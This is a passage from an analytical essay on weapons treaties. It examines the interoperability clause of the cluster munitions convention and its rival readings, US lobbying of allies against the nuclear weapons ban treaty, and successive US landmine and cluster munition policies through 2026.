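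The remaining difficulty was American bases. France had none on its soil, and Germany, under its agreements with Washington, had no legal jurisdiction over those in its territory. Britain, however, was legally responsible for bases that the United States controlled in practice, including Diego Garcia. If the Americans stored cluster munitions at these bases, Britain might breach the treaty. Britain therefore wanted text allowing members to "host" non-members that engage in banned activities, and Schraner Burgener included it in her draft.

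The draft met strong opposition on 26 May. According to the Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Summary Record of Tenth Session of the Committee of the Whole* (2008), Argentina complained that it set aside all of Article 1, when the allies had originally worried only about the ban on assistance. Mexico and Honduras wanted no such clause in the treaty. Venezuela feared that it would create two classes of member, one of which could still resort to cluster munitions. Germany called a clause essential. Australia objected to the phrase "expressly request", which it thought might cause problems on the ground.

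Zambia, speaking partly for the African group, disliked the clause but accepted it as part of a compromise. It asked that the clause refer to non-members that "may" engage in banned activities, and the final text uses "might". The Cluster Munition Coalition accepted that some governments needed to protect their troops from liability, but said those governments should not negotiate on behalf of the United States.

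On the evening of 27 May Britain accepted a version from O'Ceallaigh that dropped the reference to hosting. The next day campaigners met him and British and Canadian delegates, and asked for wording that spelled out the ban on assistance more fully. Canada refused any further change, and O'Ceallaigh left the text alone. Britain did not get explicit permission to host foreign stocks, nor did the campaigners get an explicit statement that the ban on assistance still applied in joint operations, but both could accept a text that left these questions open.

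### The narrow and the broad reading

On the narrow reading, Article 21 protects only participation in joint operations. A soldier may serve in a coalition whose other members use cluster munitions, but may not deliberately help them do so. There are three main grounds for this reading in the text. Under Article 1, states undertake "never under any circumstances" to assist in banned acts. Article 21(3) permits military cooperation but does not mention assistance in those acts. Article 21 also requires governments to make their best efforts to discourage the use of cluster munitions, which they can hardly do while helping to plan a strike with them.

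On the broad reading, the clause also permits some assistance. "Notwithstanding the provisions of Article 1" normally means that the permission prevails where it conflicts with Article 1. If joint operations never involved assistance, there would be little conflict and the phrase would have little effect. Paragraph 4 restores some of the prohibitions in Article 1 but leaves out the one on assistance. If every request for a cluster strike remained illegal, the negotiators had no need to limit the last item in paragraph 4 to cases of exclusive control.

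The broad reading seems to fit the wording of paragraphs 3 and 4 better, and the narrow reading fits the treaty as a whole. Paragraph 4 supports the broad reading less than it first appears to, because saying that paragraph 3 doesn't authorise four things doesn't mean that it authorises everything else. But "notwithstanding" is hard to reconcile with the narrow reading. Under that reading, the word could still serve to protect soldiers whose help was unintended or remote, though the negotiators could have written that far more plainly.

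The Monitor's *Interoperability and the Prohibition on Assistance* (2011) counts at least 17 members and signatories that basically agreed with the narrow reading by September 2011. It lists eight as ambiguous and three (Australia, Canada and Britain) as opposed.

Canada took the clearest position. It said that paragraph 4 "expressly and fully" sets out what is prohibited in joint operations, so anything missing from the list is allowed. Earl Turcotte, who had led Canada's negotiators in the Oslo process, resigned in March 2011 because he thought the draft national law would let Canada "aid and abet" further use of the weapons. The bill then before Australia's parliament would have let Australian personnel help plan an operation that might involve a cluster munition attack, or provide intelligence and logistics for it. Britain's law provides a defence for conduct during an international military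 operation. The government said British troops could "facilitate" operations in which a partner might use the weapons, but could not request the weapons' use where the choice was exclusively their own.

Ireland took the opposite view, saying in 2009 that any deliberate assistance would be inconsistent with the duty to discourage use. Its law contains a provision on joint operations, but the stated purpose is to prevent the prosecution of people whose help was inadvertent or only remotely connected to a banned act. Norway said in a note to its 2009 legislation that the exemption for military cooperation does not authorise members to engage in prohibited activities. Assisting is itself a prohibited activity, so Norway's note suggests the narrow reading.

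New Zealand is usually closer to Norway and Ireland than to Britain on this subject, but the Monitor lists its position as ambiguous. Its law allows mere participation in joint operations but does not waive the ban on assistance, and it forbids members of its armed forces from expressly requesting cluster munitions.

Some of The Monitor's classifications seem to favor the narrow reading, which its parent campaign supports. It lists the Netherlands as ambiguous, although Dutch ministers told parliament in 2010 that paragraph 3 prevails over Article 1 within the limits of paragraph 4, which is roughly Canada's view. But a government can read the clause broadly and still use little of the freedom it gives. The same ministers promised to urge partners not to use the weapons and to attach national restrictions to Dutch participation where the rules of engagement allowed this.

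### A call for air support

Suppose the officer is working in a coalition headquarters when ground troops come under fire. She asks for air support, and the American commander sends aircraft with cluster munitions. Whether she has done anything wrong depends on what she knew and what she asked for.

| What the officer does | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for support without knowing what the aircraft carry | Lawful | Lawful |
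| Sends target coordinates, knowing that the aircraft will probably use cluster munitions | Probably unlawful | Lawful |
| Asks for cluster munitions by name, but the Americans decide | Unlawful | Lawful, if paragraph 4 is a complete list |
| Asks for cluster munitions by name, and the choice is hers alone | Unlawful | Unlawful |

Both readings give the same result for the officer who knows nothing, the case that best justifies having a clause. Her government could have obtained the same protection from a law like Ireland's. The readings differ most when she asks for the weapon by name and the Americans have the final say; on Canada's view, she seems to be free to ask.

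In December 2008, the US State Department told its embassies that the clause would permit "a broad range of activities", but that members' personnel could not directly request or employ cluster munitions. Its summary was stricter than the treaty text on requests because it omitted the condition about exclusive control.

On either reading, her government still has its duty under paragraph 2. It should have told the Americans before the operation that it opposed the use of cluster munitions, and it would probably have to object again if it learned that they planned to use them. If they went ahead anyway, her government would not be in breach, because it only has to make its best efforts to dissuade them.

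### Foreign stocks and transit

Moving or storing an ally's munitions raises a different problem, because the member state's personnel may never touch them or take part in an operation. The treaty defines "transfer" as involving both physical movement into or out of a country and a change of ownership and control. If the United States moves its own shells across a member's territory and keeps ownership of them, the member has arguably transferred nothing, but it may still have assisted the United States in stockpiling or transferring them.

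Human Rights Watch (2024) counts at least 35 treaty members that consider both transit and foreign stockpiling prohibited. The United States reads "military cooperation and operations" as including both, as its instructions on Afghanistan showed. A senior Japanese official apparently told American diplomats in June 2008 that the two countries could still conduct operations involving American-owned cluster munitions, according to a leaked cable that The Monitor cites.

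The negotiations give some support to the stricter view, since many states opposed wording that would have explicitly permitted hosting. But leaving out that permission is weaker than banning hosting. Britain accepted the text without the wording, then said the treaty did not oblige it to remove American stocks, and asked for their removal anyway.

Germany faced the transit problem during the war in Ukraine. In July 2024 the German broadcaster NDR, citing an American military source, reported that the United States was storing M864 and M483A1 artillery shells at its Miesau depot and sending them on to Ukraine. Moscow had an obvious interest in publicising German involvement, and its state news agency TASS relayed NDR's report in *Ukraine receiving US cluster munitions from warehouses in Germany*. President Biden had by then approved five transfers of cluster munitions, according to Human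 Rights Watch.

A 2009 German law prohibits storing and transporting cluster munitions, according to Site36's *US military stockpiles cluster munitions in Germany* (2024). The blog also reports that the German parliament's research service confirmed a ban on transit in August 2023, about a month after the first American transfer.

The German government could have defended itself in several ways. It could say that it did not know what the Americans were moving, though that became harder after the broadcast. It could say that it lacked jurisdiction over American bases, which helps with the depot but much less with the roads and railways outside it. On the broad reading, it could also call the shipments military cooperation with the United States. That would stretch the clause, which was mainly meant to protect soldiers in joint operations, because German troops were not fighting in Ukraine.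 If the government knew about the shipments and let them continue, the case that it assisted a banned transfer looks fairly strong.

Other members apparently did not raise the issue through the treaty's procedure. The presidency's draft of July 2026 includes a sentence, still in brackets, stating that nobody raised a formal compliance concern during the five-year review period. Governments that sympathised with Ukraine had little reason to embarrass Germany, whatever they thought of the law.

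A planned sale may soon raise a similar question for Bulgaria, a treaty member. In August 2026 the State Department notified Congress of a proposal to send nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Türkiye to Ukraine through Turkish, Bulgarian and American companies, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026). bne IntelliNews' *Ankara ‘incompetence’ exposes sensitive US arms sale to Ukraine* reports that Congress did not formally oppose the sale during its 15-day review period and that negotiations were continuing.

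A Bulgarian company that buys and resells cluster munitions does much more than cooperate with an ally, so paragraph 3 would be unlikely to protect it, even though the paragraph mentions "nationals" as well as soldiers. Article 9 would oblige Bulgaria to prevent or punish the transaction. Handicap International knows of no member that has transferred cluster munitions for a forbidden purpose since the treaty took effect in 2010.

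### Two bans without the clause

The Mine Ban Treaty forbids assistance "in any way" and has no equivalent of Article 21. In 1997, some governments raised the same worries about joint operations, but the negotiators rejected their proposed changes to the wording. The treaty's members later reached a general, informal understanding of what the ban covers. According to Corsi and Rogers, the acts understood to be banned include planning for the use of mines, agreeing to rules of engagement that permit their use, training others to use them, providing security, storage or transport for them, and knowingly deriving military benefit from an ally's mines.

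Nearly every NATO member joined the Mine Ban Treaty, which still has 162 parties, compared with 112 for the cluster munitions treaty. American allies can evidently accept a strict ban on assistance, but this doesn't prove that they would have accepted another in 2008. As Corsi and Rogers note, the governments that objected to the ban on assistance were thinking mainly of operations with the United States, which had used cluster munitions in several conflicts. They may have thought it less likely to use mines, and vague wording in a ban on assistance causes few problems if the ally rarely uses the banned weapon.

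The nuclear ban treaty also forbids members to assist banned activities in any way, and it separately bars them from letting anyone station nuclear weapons on their territory. No NATO member has joined. A clause like Article 21 might have removed a few legal objections, but probably not the main one. An ally can give up cluster munitions and still expect the United States to defend it by other means, but an ally that relies on extended nuclear deterrence wants the United States to be ready to use nuclear weapons on its behalf. A clause that allowed this would let members encourage the threat of nuclear use, which the treaty exists to end.

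### Did the clause buy enough?

The clause, Article 21, probably helped bring in important states. Germany had called it essential, and the Irish hosts believed that if Britain stayed out, other American allies with stockpiles would find it harder to join. In September 2008 NATO's Military Committee advised that Article 21 gave allies the flexibility they needed to keep cooperating. Afghanistan's ambassador said the article had made it possible for his country to change its mind.

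Members have since destroyed 179 million submunitions, according to the presidency's draft. Germany and Britain had declared about 106 million between them, nearly 60 per cent of that total. They might well have joined without the clause, since both had accepted the Mine Ban Treaty and the British government was under heavy pressure at home. But if there had been a one in four chance that neither would have joined without it, the expected number of submunitions left in their arsenals would have been about 26 million, more than six times as many as Israel fired into Lebanon in 2006. Some of these would have reached the end of their shelf life anyway, so the real figure would be lower.

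The harm the clause does is harder to estimate. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) reports no confirmed use by any member since the treaty's adoption, but assistance is much harder to detect than use, because investigators can identify a submunition in a field but not the staff officer who passed on the coordinates. The German case may have had little effect on the fighting, because the United States could probably have sent the shells through Poland, which borders Ukraine and never joined the treaty. But it made the ban look less serious, because one of the treaty's wealthiest members apparently let the weapons through and nobody formally objected.

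On this evidence the clause was worth having, mainly because the states that benefited from it destroyed stockpiles. But the negotiators conceded more than the stated problem required. Argentina was right that a worry about assistance did not justify setting aside all of Article 1. A clause protecting soldiers whose help was unintended or remote would have dealt with most of the risk of prosecution. Canada probably would not have accepted so little, since it refused even to clarify the text two days before the treaty's adoption.

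## Pressure on allies over the nuclear ban treaty

The United States asked its allies to have nothing to do with the nuclear ban treaty, whereas it had mostly asked them to change the cluster munitions treaty or interpret it leniently. There was much less room for a compromise that would let allies join the nuclear treaty, because it has no interoperability clause and an ally that joined would give up part of its defence.

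### What a nuclear guarantee adds

Extended deterrence works only if an adversary believes that the protector might use nuclear weapons to defend an ally. NATO tries to make this credible by sharing nuclear tasks among its members. As Hill explains in *NATO and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2021), the United States, Britain and France control their own warheads, but some American warheads are stored in other European countries. Those countries keep aircraft that could deliver them.

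An ally cannot easily replace a nuclear guarantee, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) forbids it to build its own nuclear weapons. Besides its rules on assistance and stationing, the ban treaty prohibits threats to use nuclear weapons, and deterrence is a standing threat to use them. The Japan Times (2017) reported that the rule against threats strengthens the treaty but makes it harder for countries such as Japan to support.

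A protector can therefore put pressure on its ally without threatening it, by pointing to the treaty's text and letting the ally work out the consequences. But if the protector withdrew its guarantee, the ally might start a nuclear programme, which the United States would like even less than the ally signing a ban. *The Real Problem With a Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Harries, 2017) lists calls for such programmes among the possible side effects of weakening American protection.

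### The paper of October 2016

On 17 October 2016, ten days before a General Assembly committee voted on whether to start negotiations, the American mission to NATO circulated a non-paper, an unsigned, informal statement of a government's position. The mission urged allies and partners "to vote against negotiations on a nuclear weapons…ban, not to merely abstain" (Reif, 2016, *UN Approves Start of Nuclear Ban Talks*). It also asked them to "refrain from joining" the talks if they began anyway, according to ICAN (2016), the main campaign for the ban.

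The mission argued that efforts to delegitimise nuclear deterrence were "fundamentally at odds" with NATO's policies. Its practical fears came from a list of possible treaty provisions that a UN working group had collected that summer. Harries describes two of them. If allies banned the transit of nuclear weapons through their territory, airspace or waters, American forces would have trouble moving the weapons, perhaps especially in East Asia. A ban on allies taking part in nuclear planning would stop NATO from preparing as an alliance.

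The United States also warned that a ban "could impact non-parties as well as parties", even before it entered into force, according to a reader's comment on Arms Control Law's *U.S. Pressured NATO States to Vote No to the Ban Treaty* (2016). A state that signs a treaty must not defeat its object and purpose while it waits to ratify. An ally that had only signed might therefore feel obliged to stop taking part in nuclear planning, and the United States would lose that ally's help despite never joining the treaty. The commenter doubted that a signature could override a country's existing defence treaties. That seems legally right, though a nervous government might still have stopped cooperating.

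Campaigners replied that the mission was criticising a treaty that had not yet been written. The Dutch peace group PAX pointed out in *NATO and a nuclear ban* (2016) that the working group had compiled every suggestion without endorsing any, and that no proposal would stop a member from joining general defence operations with its allies. PAX proved largely right about transit, which the final text does not expressly forbid. But the text does forbid stationing, assistance and threats, so the mission had correctly identified the main conflict with NATO's policy.

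ICAN found it odd that Washington called a ban without the nuclear powers meaningless and then listed its serious military effects. Harries answers that a ban could remove no warheads and still make the American alliance system less secure. He adds that a ban works through public opinion, which affects nuclear policy in democracies but hardly at all in Russia or China. This is the best argument for the American lobbying, but it is a little harder to reconcile with Russia's own reaction. A Russian official called the proposed ban "catastrophic" and "treacherous" and said it would cause chaos. Harries did expect Moscow to scorn the ban in public while welcoming it in private, but that makes his claim about Russian interests hard to test.

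Judged against the cluster munitions cables, the paper was a warning and a request. It described harms that a ban would cause, but the passages quoted in these accounts mention no penalty that Washington would impose.

### The vote and the boycott

On 27 October the committee approved negotiations by 123 votes to 38, with 16 abstentions. Every NATO member except the Netherlands voted no. Among the nuclear-armed states, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel voted against; China, India and Pakistan abstained; and North Korea voted in favour. The French foreign ministry also asked French members of the European Parliament to oppose a resolution supporting the talks, in a letter that ICAN published.

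The Netherlands abstained after the lower house of its parliament pressed the government to vote yes. Hill, formerly NATO's chief lawyer, considers a parliamentary motion of 28 April 2016 an important reason the Netherlands decided to attend the negotiations (Chatham House, 2021). The other 28 allies did not attend.

When the nuclear ban talks opened in New York on 27 March 2017, the American ambassador, Nikki Haley, stood outside the General Assembly hall with envoys from Britain, France and other allies to denounce the talks, Bloomberg reported in *Trump's UN Envoy Seeks to Derail Nuclear Ban Conference* (2017). About 40 countries opposed the talks, according to Exchange Monitor's *U.S.: Nuke Ban Could Undermine NPT*.

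The boycott kept the alliance together but left it almost no influence on the treaty's text. In Dublin in 2008, several American allies with votes asked for a clause on joint operations and got one. In New York, only the Dutch, who eventually voted no, could ask for anything similar, and they had little to offer other delegations in return. If more allies had taken part, they might have softened the rules on assistance or threats, but hardly enough to protect extended deterrence.

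### Objecting before a rule exists

Unlike a treaty, customary international law can bind states that never signed up to it. Custom forms when states generally follow a rule because they believe the law requires it. A treaty rule can become custom this way, which would be awkward for the nuclear powers if most of the world began to treat the ban as general law.

International law gives nuclear-armed states and their allies two defences against a customary ban on nuclear weapons. First, a customary rule may never form if the states it would specially affect do not accept it, and these states have a strong claim to be specially affected. Second, if the rule forms anyway, it does not bind a persistent objector, a state that opposed the rule while it was emerging and kept opposing it afterward.

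The three Western nuclear powers started objecting on 7 July 2017, the day the conference adopted the treaty. In a joint statement quoted in TASS's *UK, US, France not to sign nuclear weapons ban treaty*, they said they did not intend "to sign, ratify or ever become party to it". They argued that joining was incompatible with nuclear deterrence and, as quoted by NDTV, that there would be "no change in the legal obligations on our countries". Britain went further the next day. In its *UK statement on treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons*, it rejected any argument that the treaty could develop customary law binding on Britain "or on other non-parties".

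NATO's governing council adopted almost the same legal language for all 29 members that September, and NATO renewed its opposition in December 2020, shortly before the treaty took effect. Hill writes for Chatham House that such detailed legal language is unusual in a council statement. He suggests that one reason for it is the treaty's preamble, which declares any use of nuclear weapons contrary to the law of war. In 1996 the International Court of Justice had said only that use would "generally" be unlawful, and had left open the case of a state in extreme danger.

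Hill thinks the ban is unlikely to become customary law in any case, but considers the statements an effective precaution and recommends repeating them from time to time. That seems sensible from NATO's point of view, because the law does not specify how often an objector must object and a statement takes little effort. The statements probably also made it harder for any ally to change its mind. NATO decides by consensus, so each government, including the Dutch one, had endorsed the position. Any government that later wanted to sign the treaty would have to publicly reject it.

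### Sweden, the letter of 2020 and Australia

In its 2017 statement, NATO also called on partner countries to "seriously reflect" on the treaty's implications. Sweden, then a partner rather than a member, had voted for negotiations in 2016 and for the treaty in 2017. It had no nuclear guarantee to lose, but it had been working more closely with NATO because it was worried about Russia.

In late summer 2017, Swedish newspapers reported that James Mattis, the US defence secretary, had written to his Swedish counterpart warning that signing the treaty would harm military cooperation between the two countries. If the reports were accurate, the warning was closer to a threat than anything quoted from the paper to NATO, because the United States itself would decide how much cooperation to continue. In January 2019, the Swedish foreign ministry published an inquiry into the consequences of joining,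 and later that year the government announced that it would not sign.

In October 2020, when the treaty had 47 of the 50 ratifications it needed to enter into force, the United States made the most direct request, asking governments that had ratified it to withdraw. The Associated Press obtained the letter and reported on it in *U.S. urges countries to withdraw from U.N. treaty banning nuclear weapons* (Los Angeles Times, 2020). The United States wrote that the treaty "turns back the clock on verification and disarmament" and endangered the NPT, and that all five original nuclear powers and the NATO allies stood "unified" in opposing the treaty's potential repercussions.

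The letter failed, as no government has withdrawn and the fiftieth ratification came on 24 October, three days after the press reported the letter. The timing suggests that the United States mainly hoped to delay entry into force. It was asking a great deal of the recipients and offering nothing in return. Many had no American security guarantee to protect and little other reason to reverse a decision they had made in public.

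Australia has an American security guarantee. Its Labor party promised in 2018 to sign the treaty once in government, subject to conditions, and won office in May 2022. That October, Australia abstained on the General Assembly's yearly resolution supporting the treaty, which it had previously opposed. The American embassy in Canberra then warned publicly that the treaty would not allow for extended deterrence relationships. This was a correct reading of the text, and Australian ministers presumably knew it already. The warning may still have mattered, because it showed Labor's supporters that the party could not easily sign and keep the alliance as it was.

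### Allies at the treaty's meetings

Governments that will not join the treaty can still send observers to its members' meetings. Germany, Norway, Belgium and the Netherlands did so in 2022, as did Australia, Finland and Sweden. The German delegation said there that joining would conflict with Germany's NATO membership. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NATO and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* argues that the decision by NATO's partners to observe did not mean they valued the alliance any less. It adds that anti-nuclear opinion has long influenced some NATO members' policies, such as Denmark's and Norway's bans on port visits by ships carrying nuclear weapons.

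The Netherlands did not return for the second meeting, in late 2023. Germany, Norway and Belgium attended that meeting but not the third, in March 2025. Australia has kept attending. By the third meeting, Finland and Sweden had both joined NATO, having applied within three months of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

An ally gives up very little by observing the treaty's meetings, since doing so creates no legal duty. Attending gives voters some evidence that the government takes disarmament seriously, and it lets diplomats argue for the alliance's view. The Europeans more likely stopped attending because they feared Russia than because the United States disapproved. The United States had opposed the treaty just as firmly in 2022, when four NATO members attended.

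### Other places to talk

The ban's opponents all said they supported disarmament by other routes. In a 2017 statement, Britain named two, neither of which has happened: bringing the 1996 nuclear test ban into force and negotiating an end to the production of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in warheads.

In a 2018 working paper for the countries preparing the next NPT review, the United States proposed a dialogue on the conditions that would make disarmament possible. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) welcomed the invitation and published a paper to encourage such a dialogue, while noting that some governments consider the duty to disarm unconditional. Washington renamed the project Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament, and about 40 countries attended its first full meeting in July 2019. Its working groups discussed why states want nuclear weapons, how to improve disarmament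 institutions and how to reduce the risk of nuclear war in the meantime.

The five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises also hold talks among themselves. They published a glossary of nuclear terms in 2015, and in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, they jointly declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

These two forums seem to differ in whether governments would have created them without a ban. The five powers began their talks in 2009, years before the ban movement took off, so the talks did not start as a way to counter it, though participants could later point to them as an alternative. The American initiative came less than a year after the treaty's adoption and addressed the same disarmament duty, so it looks much more like a counter-offer. It was not fully a rival to the treaty, however, because it never aimed at an agreement that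 anyone could join.

Neither forum has produced a binding limit or removed a warhead, though the ban treaty has not removed any either. A glossary may prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but as alternatives to the treaty, the forums gave allies little to show their voters. Even the weak cluster munitions protocol would have required governments to destroy some weapons.

Japan has its own alternative to the ban treaty, a yearly General Assembly resolution calling for the abolition of nuclear weapons. In October 2026 a committee adopted it by 150 votes to 7, with 25 abstentions, according to Jiji Press (2026). The Assembly has approved such a resolution every year since 1994, so the practice predates the ban. It lets a government under American protection support disarmament without giving up that protection. The United States and France abstained even on this resolution in 2026.

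### Two review conferences in 2026

The nuclear powers and NATO repeatedly warned that the ban would undermine the NPT. The NPT's latest review conference failed on 22 May 2026, the third in a row to do so. Goodman (2026) observes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that a single regional issue caused the deadlock each time.

Washington objected in 2015 to plans for a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East, and Moscow objected in 2022 to references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied, according to The Korea Herald's *'Looming' risk of nuclear arms race, UN proliferation meeting hears*. The 2026 dispute was about Iran, whose nuclear sites the United States had bombed the year before. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, quoted in NDTV's *UN Nuclear Treaty Talks End Without Deal Amid US-Iran Dispute*, said Washington insisted on naming Iran for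 breaking its obligations. Iran refused to be singled out and wanted the conference to condemn the attacks. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the text to a decision and told reporters that "no one blocked consensus".

By then the text contained little that anyone would want to block. Vedomosti's *Почему США, Россия и другие не договорились на конференции по ядерному оружию* (2026) reports that it had shrunk from 13 pages to seven. The deletions included a call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting their arsenals, which had expired in February (Geo News, *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations*, 2026). States without nuclear weapons complained that the nuclear powers were neglecting their duty to disarm, and the nuclear powers blamed the international situation.

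So far, there is little evidence that the ban damaged the NPT. The first of the three failed review conferences came more than a year before the General Assembly authorised talks on a ban, and none of the three failed because of it. The ban may have harmed relations in ways that do not appear in these accounts. But the failures weaken the holdouts' case for relying on the NPT instead, because its review conferences have not agreed on a final document since 2010.

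The ban treaty's members opened their own first review conference in New York on 30 November 2026 and planned to finish on 4 December with a five-year action plan. South Africa presided, and its foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, rejected the idea "that rising global tensions justify delaying disarmament", according to Africanews' *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament* (2026). Viet, this time speaking for Vietnam, called for more work to recruit members, as VietnamPlus reported in *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*. Other topics included helping victims of nuclear tests, cleaning up contaminated land and developing a way to verify disarmament. Members can do much of this without the nuclear powers, but they can't put verification into practice until one of those powers disarms.

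Countries are joining the treaty more slowly than they did at first. It gained 50 parties in the three years after it opened for signature, roughly 16 a year, and 25 in the six years since, roughly four a year. At least 21 of the 122 countries that voted for the text have neither signed nor joined. American lobbying may account for a few of these, but most treaties grow more slowly once their keenest supporters have joined.

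### Did pressure keep the allies out?

Campaigners tend to say that American pressure kept allies out of the treaty. The rival explanation is that these governments wanted nuclear protection and would have stayed out anyway. Allies would refuse to join in either case, so we can't tell from their refusal alone which explanation is right. Comparing countries with different ties to the United States is more useful.

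| Country | Tie to the United States in 2017 | Response to the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Most NATO members, Japan, South Korea, Australia | Nuclear guarantee | Boycotted the talks and stayed out |
| Netherlands | Nuclear guarantee | Attended and voted no |
| Sweden | Military cooperation, no guarantee | Voted yes, then declined to sign |
| Austria, Ireland, Malta | NATO partners, no guarantee | Joined |
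| Philippines, Thailand | Defence alliance, no open reliance on nuclear weapons | Joined |

The Philippines and Thailand both depend on American military help, so Washington could have pressed them to stay out of the treaty. Yet both joined, as did New Zealand, a NATO partner. The countries that openly rely on American nuclear weapons have all stayed out. Their desire for protection explains this pattern better than American pressure does, unless Washington pressed only the countries it protects with nuclear weapons, and it may well have pressed those countries hardest.

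The order of events also suggests that Australia opposed the ban more because it relied on American nuclear protection than because of American pressure. In August 2016, two months before the American paper, Australia had forced a vote against the working group's recommendation to begin negotiations. On 17 October, the date of the paper, the Australian ambassador told the UN that his country's opposition had been "consistent and clear". He said that a ban would not change the reality of a nuclear-armed North Korea. Earlier private pressure could have influenced him, but Australia had reason to worry about North Korea without it.

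Donald Trump's presidency provided a rougher test of whether pressure was keeping reluctant allies out of the treaty. Harries called his election in 2016 "a gift to the ban movement", because allies would find American protection less attractive with Trump in charge of it. If pressure had been the obstacle, some allies should have moved towards the treaty as their trust in Washington fell. None joined, and the European observers stopped attending in the first months of his second term. In March 2026 France announced it would enlarge its nuclear arsenal. Europeans who doubted the American guarantee seem to have wanted more nuclear protection from elsewhere.

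There is some evidence on the other side. War on the Rocks mentions a letter in which 56 former leaders of NATO countries supported the ban treaty. They may have felt free to do so because they no longer had to deal with Washington. But they were also no longer responsible for their countries' defense, so they could support a ban without having to replace the US nuclear guarantee.

Nuclear protection therefore explains better than pressure why no ally with a nuclear guarantee joined the treaty. In terms of the earlier model, the drawbacks of signing already outweighed the benefits before any pressure was added. Pressure probably had more effect on how allies stayed out. Washington is unlikely to have asked them "not to merely abstain" unless it expected some to do so, and a few might have joined the Dutch at the negotiations if nobody had asked them to stay away.

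Sweden is the strongest evidence that pressure worked, because it supported the treaty until the last step and had no American security guarantee to lose. But its government had its own reasons to want American help against Russia, and without them the reported letter would have had little force.

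## National weapons policies offered in place of joining a treaty

A substitute policy is a revocable national rule that a government presents as a reason not to join a ban. It is the easiest counter-strategy to adopt because it needs no ally, conference or vote. To outsiders, it can look much like convergence, in which a government adopts a treaty's main rules without becoming a member, sometimes as a step towards joining.

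The American cluster munitions policy of 2008 was a substitute for joining the ban. Robert Gates, the defense secretary, signed it on 19 June, less than three weeks after the Dublin conference adopted the ban. According to the Department of Defense's *New Cluster Bomb Policy Aims to Reduce Collateral Damage* (2008), a Pentagon spokeswoman said that officials saw the policy as "a viable alternative to a complete ban" and that the United States would use it in the CCW talks that had just begun. Barack Obama's landmine policy of 2014 brought the United States closer to the Mine Ban Treaty. The White House said the policy signalled a "clear aspiration to eventually accede" to the treaty, as the law and policy site Just Security reported.

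The content of a national policy is better evidence of how close a country is to joining a treaty than its president's speeches, because a president can praise a treaty for years without joining it. The 2008 US policy on cluster munitions sorted them by failure rate, a test that the Convention on Cluster Munitions doesn't use, so the military could have followed the policy fully and still been far from meeting the treaty's terms. The 2014 US policy on anti-personnel landmines was much closer to the Mine Ban Treaty, with only the exception for Korea left to resolve.

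### American landmine policy since 1996

| Policy | Rule | Date promised | Exception kept | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mines, 1996–98 (Clinton) | No use of persistent mines | Join the treaty in 2006 | Korea; self-destructing mines | Bush dropped the goal in 2004 |
| Mines, 2004 (Bush) | No use of persistent mines, even in Korea | After 2010 | Self-destructing mines | Later policies kept the rule |
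| Mines, 2014 (Obama) | No use or assistance; no new mines | None | Korea | Trump cancelled it in 2020 |
| Mines, 2020 (Trump) | Self-destructing mines only, anywhere | None | Persistent mines for training | Biden replaced it in 2022 |
| Mines, 2022 (Biden) | Treaty's main rules | None | Korea | Biden made an exception for Ukraine in 2024; Trump rescinded it in 2025 |
| Mines, 2025 (Trump) | Much the same as in 2020 | New policy within 90 days | Persistent mines for training | Interim rule |
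| Cluster munitions, 2008 (Bush) | At most 1 per cent unexploded | After 2018 | Older munitions until then | Pentagon dropped the deadline in 2017 |
| Cluster munitions, 2017 (Trump) | Reliability tests for new purchases | None | Existing stocks until replaced | Still the latest policy in March 2026 |

Persistent mines, called "dumb" mines in the 1990s debate, cannot destroy or deactivate themselves. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Anti-Personnel Landmine Use Policy* (2024), Clinton stopped their use outside Korea and, after refusing to sign the treaty, set a goal of joining it in 2006. George W. Bush abandoned that goal but promised to give up persistent mines everywhere after 2010. His policy was stricter than Clinton's on persistent mines, but it was a substitute for joining the treaty because it let the army use self-destructing mines anywhere and indefinitely.

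In 2014 Obama said the United States would make and buy no more antipersonnel mines, even to replace old ones. Later that year he gave up using them outside Korea and promised to destroy the stocks not needed there. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, welcomed the policy but expected little practical difference, because the United States already largely complied with the treaty, and noted that the promise to destroy stocks had no timetable. The Pentagon put the stockpile at just over 3 million mines in 2014, and officials still put it at about 3 million in 2022, according to Landmine Monitor (2024). These figures are rounded, but they don't suggest that many mines were destroyed.

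Donald Trump cancelled Obama's policy in January 2020. Vic Mercado, a senior Pentagon official, called landmines "a vital tool" that the military "cannot responsibly forgo". Combatant commanders, the generals and admirals who run American operations in a region or a field of warfare, could now use self-destructing mines anywhere in "exceptional circumstances". The Pentagon said the goal of joining the treaty had been dropped because the strategic environment had changed since 2016. Joe Biden restored most of Obama's rules in June 2022.

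On 2 December 2025, after Trump had rescinded Biden's landmine policy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an interim policy in a memo from the Department of War (2025), the administration's new name for the Department of Defense. It repeats much of the Department of Defense's *DoD Policy on Landmines* (2020), including the rule that every mine must be built to destroy itself within 30 days. But the Pentagon is now to destroy only mines that are inoperable or unsafe, whereas the 2020 policy had it keep destroying the persistent mines left in its inactive stockpiles.

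Hegseth wanted a recommendation for a permanent policy within 90 days, by 2 March 2026. A month after that date, Human Rights Watch was still asking him what American policy was, in *US use of air-dropped landmine systems in Iran* (2026). Images from Iran seemed to show American antivehicle mines near villages. The Mine Ban Treaty doesn't cover antivehicle mines, but the Gator system that scatters them also scatters antipersonnel mines. Landmine Monitor's 2026 report, quoted in Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026), says only that American forces "may have used" antivehicle mines. Hegseth's policy permits the use of antipersonnel mines in Iran, which Biden's would have forbidden.

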